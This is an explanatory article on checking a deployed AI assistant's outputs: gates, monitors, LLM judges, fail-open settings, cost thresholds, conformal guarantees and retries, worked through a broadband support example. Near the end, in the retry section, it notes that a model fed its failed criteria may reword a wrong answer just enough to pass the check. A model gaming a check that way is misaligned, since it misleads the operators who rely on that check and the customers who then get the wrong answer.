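# Checking AI outputs in live use: continuous evaluation, and validating recommendations before anyone acts on them

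## What is checked, against what standard, and at which point

Organisations have reason to keep testing an AI system after release, because it receives questions that nobody tried beforehand and its answers can get worse without any error message. Operators score a stream of live outputs to estimate how often the system departs from what they expect. They also check outputs before passing them to the person who will act on them.

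Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that validated methods for monitoring, and even a common vocabulary, are still at an early stage. They give two reasons why tests before release are not enough: they mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions.

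### The path of one request

For example, a broadband company might have an assistant that answers customers' questions from its help pages. A customer on day 20 of a new contract asks whether they can still cancel without a fee. The software searches the help pages for the passages closest in meaning to the question, a step called retrieval. It then sends them to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, which drafts a reply saying yes, new customers have 30 days. After a check of the draft, the customer receives it and the software logs the question, the passages and the reply. Later, another program scores a sample of that log.

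GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, works much like this. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, an account published by the Government Digital Service in October 2025, the software first compares the question with patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects it on a match. If nothing matches, it stores the question, searches an index of roughly 700,000 passages and has a model draft an answer. A second model call checks the draft, and the user sees it, with links to the source pages, only if it passes. The team keeps questions and answers for 12 months so that it can analyse them.

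A check can run at any of these points, but the later it runs, the less it can prevent. A check on the question can keep personal data out of the log and block an attempt to manipulate the system, but it can't assess an answer that hasn't been written yet. A check at retrieval can discard an expired or irrelevant page before the model uses it. A check on the finished draft is the company's last chance to keep a wrong answer from the customer, and it can do so only if the software holds back the whole draft. Many assistants send their replies piece by piece as the model writes them. LangWatch, whose software passes requests between applications and models, can cut off such a stream, but the recipient keeps the pieces already sent.

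After delivery, the customer can still follow the links. Scoring the log comes too late to help that customer unless the company sends a correction, but it can show that the assistant has been promising 30 days all week. The log needs to include the intermediate steps as well as the reply. Langfuse's *LLM Evaluation*, a vendor's guide updated in July 2026, points out that a team scoring only the final answer cannot tell whether a fault arose in retrieval or in the writing.

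### What counts as the right answer

Every check compares an output with something. That standard is the expected behaviour, and it usually comes from one of five places. For the cancellation question they might look like this:

- A rule: any reply about billing must contain a link to a help page.
- A source document: the cancellation page that the software retrieved. The degree to which such documents support the claims in a reply is its groundedness.
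- A reference answer: the reply that a support specialist wrote for this very question.
- A written rubric, meaning a list of criteria for a grader, such as "answers the question asked" and "names any fee".
- An earlier version: last month's release gave 14 days, the new one gives 30, so somebody should look.

Operators can set numerical standards for these checks. Under arc42's *Grounded Customer Support Answer*, an example requirement for a customer support assistant, source passages must support at least 98% of the factual claims in a weekly set of 500 or more question-and-answer pairs. Every answer that makes factual claims about products or billing must also link to an approved document.

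The standard for a check is separate from the tool that applies it, though the two are easily confused. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models help to decide whether software works correctly, and sorted them by what could justify a verdict. Just over half used no specification. The review stresses that using an "LLM as a judge" is a way to produce a verdict and is not in itself a reason to trust it. The review covers models that test software, not tests of models, but the same point applies. If an operator asks a second model whether the 30-day reply is correct without giving it the page or a rubric, the only standard left is what that model learned in training, which is unlikely to include one company's cancellation terms.

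A reply can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the company shortened the period to 14 days in March, but the search index still holds the old page. The 30-day reply is then fully grounded in the retrieved page but wrong. tianpan.co's *Stale Retrieval* (2026) concludes that groundedness checks cannot catch this failure, because the page itself is out of date.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests how easily an outdated page misleads a model. It uses 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed, and measures how often one outdated document overturned an answer that the model got right unaided. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of the correct answers from Llama and 37% of those from Qwen, two families of openly available models. An instruction to follow the document raised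 the figures to 66% and 75%. That second condition is uncomfortably close to how a support assistant is set up, because its builders want it to answer only from the company's pages. GDS, for example, tells its model to ignore what it learned in training. Outdated documents overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer and more accurate model.

Stating when the old evidence stopped applying worked best. In a separate test on 50 of the cases, dates alone changed the answers little, but an explicit end date led the larger Qwen model to switch correctly in all 50 and the larger Llama model in at least 47. This is a reason for the broadband company to add a check at retrieval or keep its index up to date, as GOV.UK's publishing system does by sending each new or changed page to the index as it appears.

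An answer can also draw on a current page and still be wrong. *Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*, by Salesforce engineers Shanmugam and Deb, describes an assistant that refuses a customer's return because the 90-day limit has passed. The limit and purchase date are correct, but the customer qualifies for an exception that the software never retrieved. Checking the citations makes a reader more confident in the wrong answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including separate ones for groundedness in the retrieved content and factual accuracy against GOV.UK sources.

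### Live answers come without an answer key

Before release, a team can run the assistant on a fixed set of questions with known answers. According to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), these sets are small, often a hundred or so examples, chosen to cover core features, old bugs and known edge cases. The set may well include the day-20 question.

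Live customers ask questions for which nobody has written down the right reply. One customer moved house on day 12, got the router a week late and wants to know when the period began. To find the answer, a specialist would have to look up the terms and work through the case, which is the job the company gave to the assistant. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) likewise states that for many systems, the only way to know whether an output is right is to do the work again.

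Checks on live traffic therefore test whether the retrieved page supports the reply, or whether the reply addresses the question, but not whether the reply is true. Specialists can write reference answers afterwards for a few cases. Customers' own signals, such as a thumbs-down or a rephrased question, cost nothing, but Langfuse warns that they are sparse and noisy.

The answers in a fixed test set are known, but the set gradually stops resembling what customers ask. The help pages also change, the supplier updates the model, and someone may replace the scoring program. Drift is any such change over time that alters real or measured quality. Both guides recommend continually turning failures found in live use into new test cases.

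### Gates, monitors and the five kinds of checker

A gate is a check that runs before an output reaches its user and can stop, change or redirect it. Vendors usually call this a "guardrail". A monitor scores outputs after delivery to estimate quality and raise alarms. The checker is whatever examines the output in either role. It can pass a bad output (a missed error) or stop a good one (a false block).

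Five kinds of checker are in common use, and they differ in what they can detect.

- A rule is a fixed test in code: a pattern for card numbers, a list of banned words, a requirement that a link be present. It is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it detects only what somebody could write down exactly. No pattern reveals that 30 should be 14.
- A similarity score measures how close a reply is to another text, such as a reference answer or last month's reply. It tolerates different wording, and for that reason it can miss a small difference that matters. "You have 30 days" and "you have 14 days" are nearly the same sentence.
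- A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to recognise one category, such as hate speech or attempts to manipulate the system. Outside its category it is blind.
- An LLM judge is a large language model that an operator has prompted to grade another model's output. It can compare a reply with a page or a rubric, so it can flag unsupported claims and evasive answers. If the page is out of date, its verdict will be too.
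- A person can open the customer's account, notice a missing exception and ring a colleague. People are also slow and expensive, and they cannot read everything.

Operators often arrange these checkers in a cascade, with the cheapest to run first, and only doubtful outputs go on to the next checker.

Practitioners disagree about which checkers belong in a gate. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* reserves gates mainly for simple tests that catch clear-cut failures within a few milliseconds, and leaves correctness and completeness to monitors. Its companion piece, *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, says that a slow LLM judge should almost never run before the user sees an answer, though the trade-off may differ from case to case. GOV.UK Chat does use an LLM judge as a gate. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers'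 documentation of April 2026, a second model call compares each answer with numbered rules, such as those against political rhetoric or advice on anything illegal, and returns either a pass or the numbers of the broken rules. The developers may accept the delay because a government service has more to lose from one bad answer than most services do.

### When an output fails, and when the checker does

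A gate needs more parts than a monitor. In *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, Bhavsar lists a detector, a threshold that turns the detector's output into yes or no, an action, a fallback, and a feedback loop for improving the other parts. Designs differ most in the action they take.

The bluntest option is to block the reply and tell the customer that the assistant cannot answer. Redacting removes only the offending part. This works for a stray phone number, but a reply about cancellation terms is useless without the cancellation period. The gate can also have the model regenerate its draft. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes a toolkit that includes the criteria the first draft failed in the repeated request. The new draft needs its own check because it may contain new faults, and the customer has to wait. Alternatively, the software can substitute a safe, prewritten reply ("for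 cancellation terms, see this page") or hand the conversation to a person. Sending a doubtful output to a person or a stronger checker is called escalation.

Guardrails AI offers one more setting, which records the failure but still delivers the reply, so the check acts as a monitor instead of a gate. Only this setting and one that raises an error for the application to handle work when the reply is sent piece by piece. Asking the model again, repairing the reply and withholding it all require the complete text.

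A checker may fail to return a verdict because the network drops or the judge takes too long. A gate fails open if it then lets the output through, and fails closed if it blocks it. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, written for a security plug-in, describes this as a choice between security and availability. LangWatch fails closed by default and waits up to five seconds for the verdict on a complete response. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails Overview* describes a default of failing open, so requests continue when the checking service has an error.

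The toolkit in OpenAI's *Quickstart* also fails open by default. This setting is called "fail-safe", which a newcomer could easily take to mean the opposite, and the stricter setting is called "fail-secure". Under the default, a check that could not run gives the same result as one that ran and found no violation. The documentation's example of such an error is an invalid model name, so a typing mistake in the settings could disable a check for weeks while the records show no violations. LangWatch does not count an unfinished check as a pass, and it marks the requests that it lets through unchecked. An operator whose system fails open needs at least that mark, or the monitor's figures will count unchecked replies as good ones.

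### Answers that inform and recommendations that people act on

How much checking an output needs depends on what it will be used for. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), distinguishes three uses of medical software: informing care without triggering any immediate or near-term action, driving care by guiding the next test or treatment, and directly treating or diagnosing. It combines the software's use with the seriousness of the patient's condition to assign one of four categories of impact. For a critical condition, software that informs care falls in the second category, and software that diagnoses falls in the fourth, which is the highest.

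The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes the agency's position that software for time-critical decisions may leave a clinician no chance to review the basis of a recommendation independently. If the clinician has no time to check, any checking has to happen before the recommendation reaches them.

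The IMDRF scale is based on the manufacturer's intended use, but readers may use the output differently. GDS says GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists decisions, and encourages users to verify its answers through the links. Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, and it too supplied a link. In 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, who had to fly after a grandmother's death, that they could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. The linked page ruled out claims after travel, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and bought two full-price tickets. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

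A recommendation also has to meet standards besides factual accuracy. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in industrial plants, checks, among other things, whether the evidence is still valid, whether the system has the authority to advise the step, whether anyone can reverse the step, and whether the case should go to someone else. A hard failure on one of its gates rules the advice out, however well it scores elsewhere. Before anyone relies on such a system, its operators can do a silent run (also called shadow mode or a silent trial), in which they run it on live cases but hide its outputs from the people who decide.

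### Three meanings of "coverage"

An operator who reports "95% coverage" may mean the sampling rate, which is the share of live outputs that a given checker examines, or the release rate, which is the share that the gate lets through to customers without human help. Suppose the broadband assistant writes 10,000 replies a day. If a pattern check for phone numbers examines all of them and an LLM judge scores 500 after delivery, the sampling rate is 100% for the pattern check and 5% for the judge. If the gate lets 9,400 replies through, the release rate is 94%. A high release rate may mean that the assistant writes good replies or that the gate lets bad ones through.

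Failure coverage is the range of failures that at least one check looks for, and neither percentage measures it. The sample configuration in OpenAI's guide has a single check on the model's output, which looks for email addresses and phone numbers. It would examine every reply the broadband assistant wrote and still let the promise of 30 days reach the customer each time.

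## Deciding when to hold an answer back

Suppose a large support service writes 100,000 answers a day, 2% of them are wrong, and a checker blocks 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Of the 2,000 wrong answers, the checker blocks 1,800 and releases 200. Of the 98,000 right answers, it blocks 4,900 and releases 93,100. In total, it blocks 6,700 answers, of which only 27% are wrong, and releases 93,300, of which 0.21% are wrong.

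The gate blocked nine out of ten wrong answers, but almost three-quarters of the answers it blocked were correct. Staff who review the blocked answers will mostly see correct ones, so they may well conclude that the checker is broken.

### The same checker at other base rates

The base rate is the share of drafts that are wrong before any check. Here is the same checker, on the same 100,000 answers, at five base rates:

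| Base rate | Blocked per day | Wrong among blocked | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 5,425 | 8.3% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 6,700 | 27% | 0.21% |
| 10% | 13,500 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 22,000 | 82% | 2.6% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a draft is wrong are 2 to 98. A block multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and a pass divides them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%). These multipliers depend on the checker, but the starting odds depend on the assistant's error rate. If that rate falls to 0.1%, 98% of blocked drafts will be correct, even if the checker hasn't changed.

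The checker's two error rates also affect different outcomes. At a base rate of 2%, cutting false blocks from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of blocked answers from 6,700 to 2,780 but barely change the error rate among released answers. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% would halve the number of wrong answers that customers receive and slightly increase the number blocked.

### When an escalation is worth its price

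Many checkers return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the gate holds a draft back. Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, L the loss from releasing a wrong answer, and c the loss from escalating a draft to somebody who will get it right. The expected loss is pL if the operator releases the draft and c if the operator escalates it, so the operator should escalate when p exceeds c/L.

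If a wrong answer costs the company £50 and an escalation takes £2 of staff time, escalating is worthwhile when the answer has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If 2% of all answers are wrong, a blocked answer has a 27% chance of being wrong, and 6,700 escalations cost £13,400 and prevent £90,000 of damage. If 0.1% are wrong, that chance falls to 1.8%. The escalations then cost £10,170 and prevent £4,500 of damage, so the operator would do better to block fewer answers or switch the checker off. The gate breaks even when about 0.23% of all answers are wrong.

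Some gates withhold an answer when nobody is available to review it, so the customer loses the value of the answer if it was right. If a right answer is worth V, a wrong one causes a loss of L, and p is the probability that the answer is wrong, withholding makes sense when p exceeds V/(V + L).

The threshold c/L is a form of Chow's rule, published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability that an answer is right. If escalation costs a fifth as much as an error, the operator needs to know only whether that probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection vary from case to case, which suits a support desk, where a disputed cancellation takes far more staff time than a question about a blinking router.

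The rule needs scores to be accurate near the threshold. A score of 4% is calibrated if about 4% of the drafts that receive it are wrong. Suppose the checker gives a score of 3% to a group of drafts, but 10% of them are wrong. The gate releases them at an average cost of £5 each, when escalating them would have cost £2 each. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

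LLM judges often make this error. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of human annotators. The model agreed with the annotators 72% of the time, but its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the average gap was 37 points. Asking the models to state their confidence in words or numbers did not help much. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the usual confidence measures for judges as often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive. The problem may depend on the task. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) cites evidence that a model's probabilities are often well calibrated when the question is whether an answer is factually correct.

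### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

The threshold c/L assumes that escalation always ends in a right answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer overlooks a share m of the wrong drafts and spoils a share f of the right ones. Escalation now costs c plus L times the chance that the customer still gets a wrong answer, which is pm + (1 − p)f. The operator should escalate when

p > (c/L + f) / (1 − m + f).

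When c/L is 4%, the threshold is 4% if the reviewer makes no errors. It rises to 6.2% if the reviewer misses 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of right ones, and to 10.6% if the reviewer misses the same share but spoils 5% of right ones.

The effect on customers is larger than you would expect from the change in threshold. In the original example, the more careful of these reviewers lets through 360 of the 1,800 blocked wrong answers and turns 49 good ones into wrong ones. Customers then receive 609 wrong answers a day, 200 that the gate missed and 409 from the reviewer. That is still far fewer than 2,000, but improving the checker would address only a third of them.

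m is also unlikely to be the same for all drafts. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each case. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases where the judge gave a verdict, and 82% on cases where it abstained. A gate that escalates doubtful cases therefore tends to send reviewers the ones that people also find hard.

### Ranking drafts by doubt

Even a badly calibrated score is useful if wrong drafts tend to score worse than right ones. The operator can then release the drafts with the best scores and hold back the rest, an approach called selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in every such system between how accurate its answers are and how often it answers, and calls both extremes inadequate for practical use.

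A curve shows the trade-off, with the release rate on the horizontal axis and the error rate among released answers on the vertical axis. At a release rate of 100%, the error rate equals the base rate, which is 2% in the running example. The gate described at the start is one point on the curve, at a release rate of 93.3% and an error rate of 0.21%. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat line at 2%. A score that perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones keeps the error rate at zero up to a release rate of 98%.

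There are two reasons to doubt a draft, which Hendrickx and colleagues call ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, such as the customer who moved house on day 12 and got the router a week late, the available information does not settle the answer. A novel case, such as a question about a tariff launched this morning, resembles nothing in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers learn only to tell categories apart, so their confidence can reveal ambiguity but does not reliably show that a case is new. An operator may need a separate check for novelty.

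Real curves do not always improve smoothly as the gate gets stricter. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses a panel of votes from an LLM judge to predict the results of A/B tests, live comparisons of two versions of a product. Agreement with the test results, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.14 over all cases. It rose to 0.29 on the 49% of cases where one version won the panel's vote by a clear margin, and to 0.30 on the 38% with a still clearer margin. On the 25% where the panel was unanimous, it fell to 0.27. The uncertainty around all these figures is wide (0.11 to 0.47 for the 49%), so the dip may be noise. The paper also warns that choosing the best of four thresholds after seeing the results can make that threshold look better than it is. An operator who picks a threshold by looking at a curve runs the same risk.

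### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that allows for luck. It treats each possible threshold as unsafe until the labelled data show otherwise. Applied to the support service, it might go like this:

1. The operator decides how high the error rate among released answers may be, here 1%, and what risk of approving an unsafe threshold is tolerable, here 10%. The operator also lists the candidate thresholds, from strictest to loosest, before looking at any labels.
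2. Specialists label a random sample of 2,000 drafts as right or wrong. The sample has to include drafts that the gate would block.
3. For each threshold, the operator counts the drafts it would release and the wrong ones among them.
4. The operator supposes that the true error rate is 1% and calculates the probability of seeing so few wrong answers by luck. This is the p-value.
5. Starting with the strictest threshold, the operator moves down the list for as long as the p-value stays at or below 10%, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

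With 40 wrong drafts in the sample, the counts could look like this:

| Drafts released | Wrong among them | Error rate in the sample | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.017 | pass |
| 1,200 | 5 | 0.42% | 0.020 | pass |
| 1,700 | 11 | 0.65% | 0.084 | pass |
| 1,860 | 16 | 0.86% | 0.32 | stop |

The operator releases 85% of drafts. Releasing 93% also gave an error rate below 1% in the sample, but a threshold with a true error rate of 1% would produce a sample error rate that low about a third of the time.

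The order of testing matters because every additional test gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% among the four thresholds, so each needs a p-value of 2.5% or less. In this example, only the two strictest would pass, and the release rate would drop to 60%. Testing in a fixed order makes this division unnecessary, because the procedure can go wrong only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

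The guarantee holds however good or bad the checker is. If the checker is poor, either the threshold must be strict or no threshold passes. The algorithm in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) returns no threshold if none is safe.

Jung and colleagues measured what happens without this allowance for luck. They used 500 labelled comparisons of summaries to set thresholds, aiming for 90% agreement with human annotators, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the loosest threshold that met the target in the labelled sample also met it on the test data in only 47.5% of splits. Fixed-order testing with a series of three judges met the target in 90.8% of splits, close to the theoretical guarantee of 90%, and gave verdicts on only slightly fewer cases (55.7%, compared with 57.7%).

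Proving a lower error rate takes many more labelled drafts. To certify 1% at this level of confidence, an operator needs at least 230 labelled drafts that the gate would release, with no errors among them. To certify 0.2%, roughly the rate achieved by the gate described at the start, the operator needs at least 1,151, and a single error raises that number.

### A guarantee on average

*Conformal Risk Control*, a later paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), describes a method that needs less calculation but gives a weaker guarantee. The operator assigns each question a loss of 1 if the gate releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For each threshold, the operator adds up the losses in the labelled sample, adds 1, and divides by the sample size plus 1. The operator then uses the loosest threshold for which the result stays within the limit.

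In the table above, the threshold that releases 1,700 drafts gives (11 + 1)/2,001, or just under 0.6%, so it satisfies a limit of 6 wrong releases per 1,000 questions. The next threshold gives 0.85%, which exceeds the limit.

The extra 1 represents the next customer's question, assuming it goes wrong. If the average loss over all 2,001 cases is still within the limit, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss is within the limit too.

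This differs from the Learn-then-Test guarantee in two ways. First, the limit applies to wrong releases per question asked, so holding answers back helps to meet it. Second, the limit holds on average over the labelled samples an operator might have drawn. An operator who drew a lucky sample may end up above the limit, whereas Learn-then-Test keeps the chance of that below a chosen level.

The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Wrong releases per question meet this condition, because holding back more drafts cannot release more wrong ones. The error rate among released answers can violate it, since a stricter threshold may remove mainly good drafts. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out one repair, which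 replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can still hold without the condition if the choice of threshold is stable, which roughly means that one more case would barely change it.

These guarantees don't ensure that a gate is useful. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes that a system that never answers satisfies the bound trivially. An operator who reports a guaranteed error rate should therefore report the release rate with it.

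### When new cases stop resembling the labelled ones

Both methods assume that new questions and drafts come from the same source as the labelled ones, as if they had all been shuffled together. This assumption regularly fails in live services.

Suppose specialists label the sample in February, before the broadband company cuts its cancellation period from 30 days to 14. If the checker then passes 1,000 outdated answers a day, the number of wrong answers released daily rises from 200 to about 1,200. Because "30 days" is still marked as correct in the February labels, repeating the calculation with them would wrongly show that the gate is safe.

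The fix depends on what has changed. If customers merely ask more about billing than they used to, the operator can give the billing cases in the sample more weight, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average guarantee then still holds. This works only if the same question still has the same chance of getting a wrong answer. When the rules behind the answers change, the operator needs new labels. For any other kind of change, the paper gives a bound that loosens as the new cases differ more from the old ones, but an operator will seldom know how much they differ.

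Replacing the model that writes the drafts is another such change. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using a basic set of tests as the checker and a much larger set to establish which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found on much the same tasks that weaker models produce more false passes, measured as a share of all the programs that pass. Both findings can hold because a weak model writes many more wrong programs, so they make up more of what passes even though each one is less likely to get through. An operator who upgrades the model may therefore have fewer wrong drafts but a checker that misses a larger share of them, and has to measure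 both again.

The guarantees have held under some milder changes. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, they still met the target more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues gave their judge access to web search, then ran the same searches again about three months later. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the average error rate stayed below the target. The questions and the right answers had not changed, though, so this drift was much milder than in the cancellation example.

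### Judges that pass the case on

A judge model with low confidence in its verdict can pass the case to a stronger judge instead of abstaining. In *Trust or Escalate*, Mistral-7B judges each case first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases where Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 takes what remains. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the case gets no verdict. Fixed-order testing from Learn-then-Test sets each judge's confidence threshold.

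To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues ask the same model five times. Each request includes five example judgments from a different human annotator, and confidence is low when the five answers disagree. With GPT-4, this cut the average error in confidence from 22 points to about 10. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, the three judges reached a verdict in 63% of cases, and GPT-4 was needed for only 17.5% of those verdicts.

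Badshah and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. When the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again using the results. A second threshold determines whether the system accepts the new verdict or leaves the case to a person. In one test with a limit of 20% wrong verdicts, web search raised the share of cases with an accepted verdict from 7% to 82%. With a limit of 5%, the system accepted at most 21% of cases on any of the four question sets, and almost none on the two hardest. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments try many pairs and pick the best, so the paper also reports a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction.

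Such results do not apply directly to a gate, because they limit the error rate of the judge's verdicts. When 98% of drafts are right, a judge that approves everything is wrong in only 2% of its verdicts, so it would meet a 5% limit without catching any of the wrong drafts. An operator who adapts these methods has to count errors among the released drafts only, as in the worked example above.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that when a judge has to pick the best of many candidate answers, higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer mistakes, because the judge's probability is spread over so many options. They measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement with people than a looser one. For one large judge, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and in 34% with 20, where 50% would mean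 that confidence is useless. They propose drawing up a shortlist that very probably contains the best answer, then either picking from it or abstaining. If each stage may fail 10% of the time, the guarantee for the whole process is 81%.

### What a second checker can and cannot repair

A second checker can examine either the drafts that the first one blocked or the drafts that it passed, and the two choices have nearly opposite effects. In an extension of the original example, the second checker has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

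If it examines the 6,700 blocked drafts, it releases 4,655 good ones and 180 wrong ones. Only 1,865 drafts remain blocked, but customers now receive 380 wrong answers, up from 200. If it examines the 93,300 passed drafts instead, customers receive only 20 wrong answers, but blocked good drafts rise from 4,900 to 9,555.

In a cascade, later checkers can keep good drafts from being held back. But a wrong draft that the cheap first checker passes with high confidence skips them and reaches the customer, however strong the last checker is.

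It is also optimistic to assume that checks miss errors independently. Iyengar studied eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. If half of the 200 errors in the example would get past any checker, a second check on passed drafts leaves 110 wrong answers, rather than the 20 expected if the checks were independent.

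For the same reason, a vote among judges can make a gate worse. On MATH-500, replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so passing the check became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote helped by cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A vote amplifies whatever verdict most judges give, so an operator has to test on labelled cases whether most of them accept wrong answers.

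### Trying again until the check passes

When a draft is blocked, the software can get a new one from the model and check it instead of escalating the blocked one. Whether this is safe depends on why the first draft was wrong.

Suppose errors are pure accidents, so that every new draft has a 2% chance of being wrong regardless of the question. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case. If a is the probability that a draft is right and passes the check, and s the probability that a draft passes at all, then after up to N attempts the customer has a right answer with probability

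(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, the share of passing drafts that are right, stays the same however many attempts are made. The second, the chance that at least one draft passes, rises towards 1 with more attempts. With the figures from the example, three attempts raise the release rate from 93.3% to 99.97% while the share of released answers that are wrong stays at 0.21%, so retrying is almost free of risk in this case.

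Now suppose that 2% of questions always lead to wrong drafts, perhaps because the right page is missing from the index, and the other 98% always lead to right ones. If the checks are independent, a wrong draft has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, so the chance that one gets through in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Customers receive 542 wrong answers a day, up from 200, but the number of questions sent to staff falls from 6,700 to 1,470, almost all of which need a person.

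A draft that passes on the first attempt has a 0.21% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 3.7% for a draft that passes on the second attempt and 41% for one that passes on the third, because by then most of the easy questions have already been answered. If the threshold for this chance is 4%, the operator should allow one retry and then escalate. This also has the lowest daily cost. At £50 per wrong answer and £2 per escalation, and leaving out the cost of generating drafts, one attempt costs £23,400 a day, two cost £22,730 and three cost £30,040.

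Real questions lie between these extremes, but closer to the unfavourable one than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B is right in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. Iyengar calculates that if every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

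Stroebl and colleagues tested the consequences on programming tasks. They generated 200 programs per task and submitted the first one that passed the basic tests, scoring 1 point for a right program and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models, even though the scoring ignored the expense of generating programs. With high enough penalties, the best number was zero. False passes became more common with more attempts because the easy tasks were solved early. The increase was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

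A gate without a second attempt can also do harm if an unanswered question counts as a failure. Iyengar reports that an AI agent repaired 32.5% of a set of real software bugs when its only attempt was accepted without a check. With an LLM judge as a gate, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and the agent could not try again. This scoring ignores the damage a bad repair can cause, so an operator who is concerned about that damage may still prefer the gate.

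The 27% figure assumes that each new check is independent of earlier ones. If the model repeats the same mistake and the checker gives the same verdict every time, the chance stays at 10% and retries add no wrong answers. The chance could also exceed 27%. Some tools, such as Guardrails AI's, send the model the criteria its last draft failed. This helps if the model can fix the fault, but if it can't, the feedback may just lead it to reword a wrong answer so that it passes.

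## Estimating the error rate from live traffic

Suppose the support service in the worked example switches its gate off and keeps the checker running as a monitor. All 100,000 answers a day now reach customers and 2% are wrong, but the company doesn't know this error rate. The monitor has to estimate it from a sample and raise an alarm when it rises.

### Which answers to check

If specialists check 500 answers drawn at random and find 10 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. Its width depends on the number of answers checked and very little on the fraction sampled, so checking 500 answers out of 10,000 gives about as precise an estimate as checking 500 out of 100,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks.

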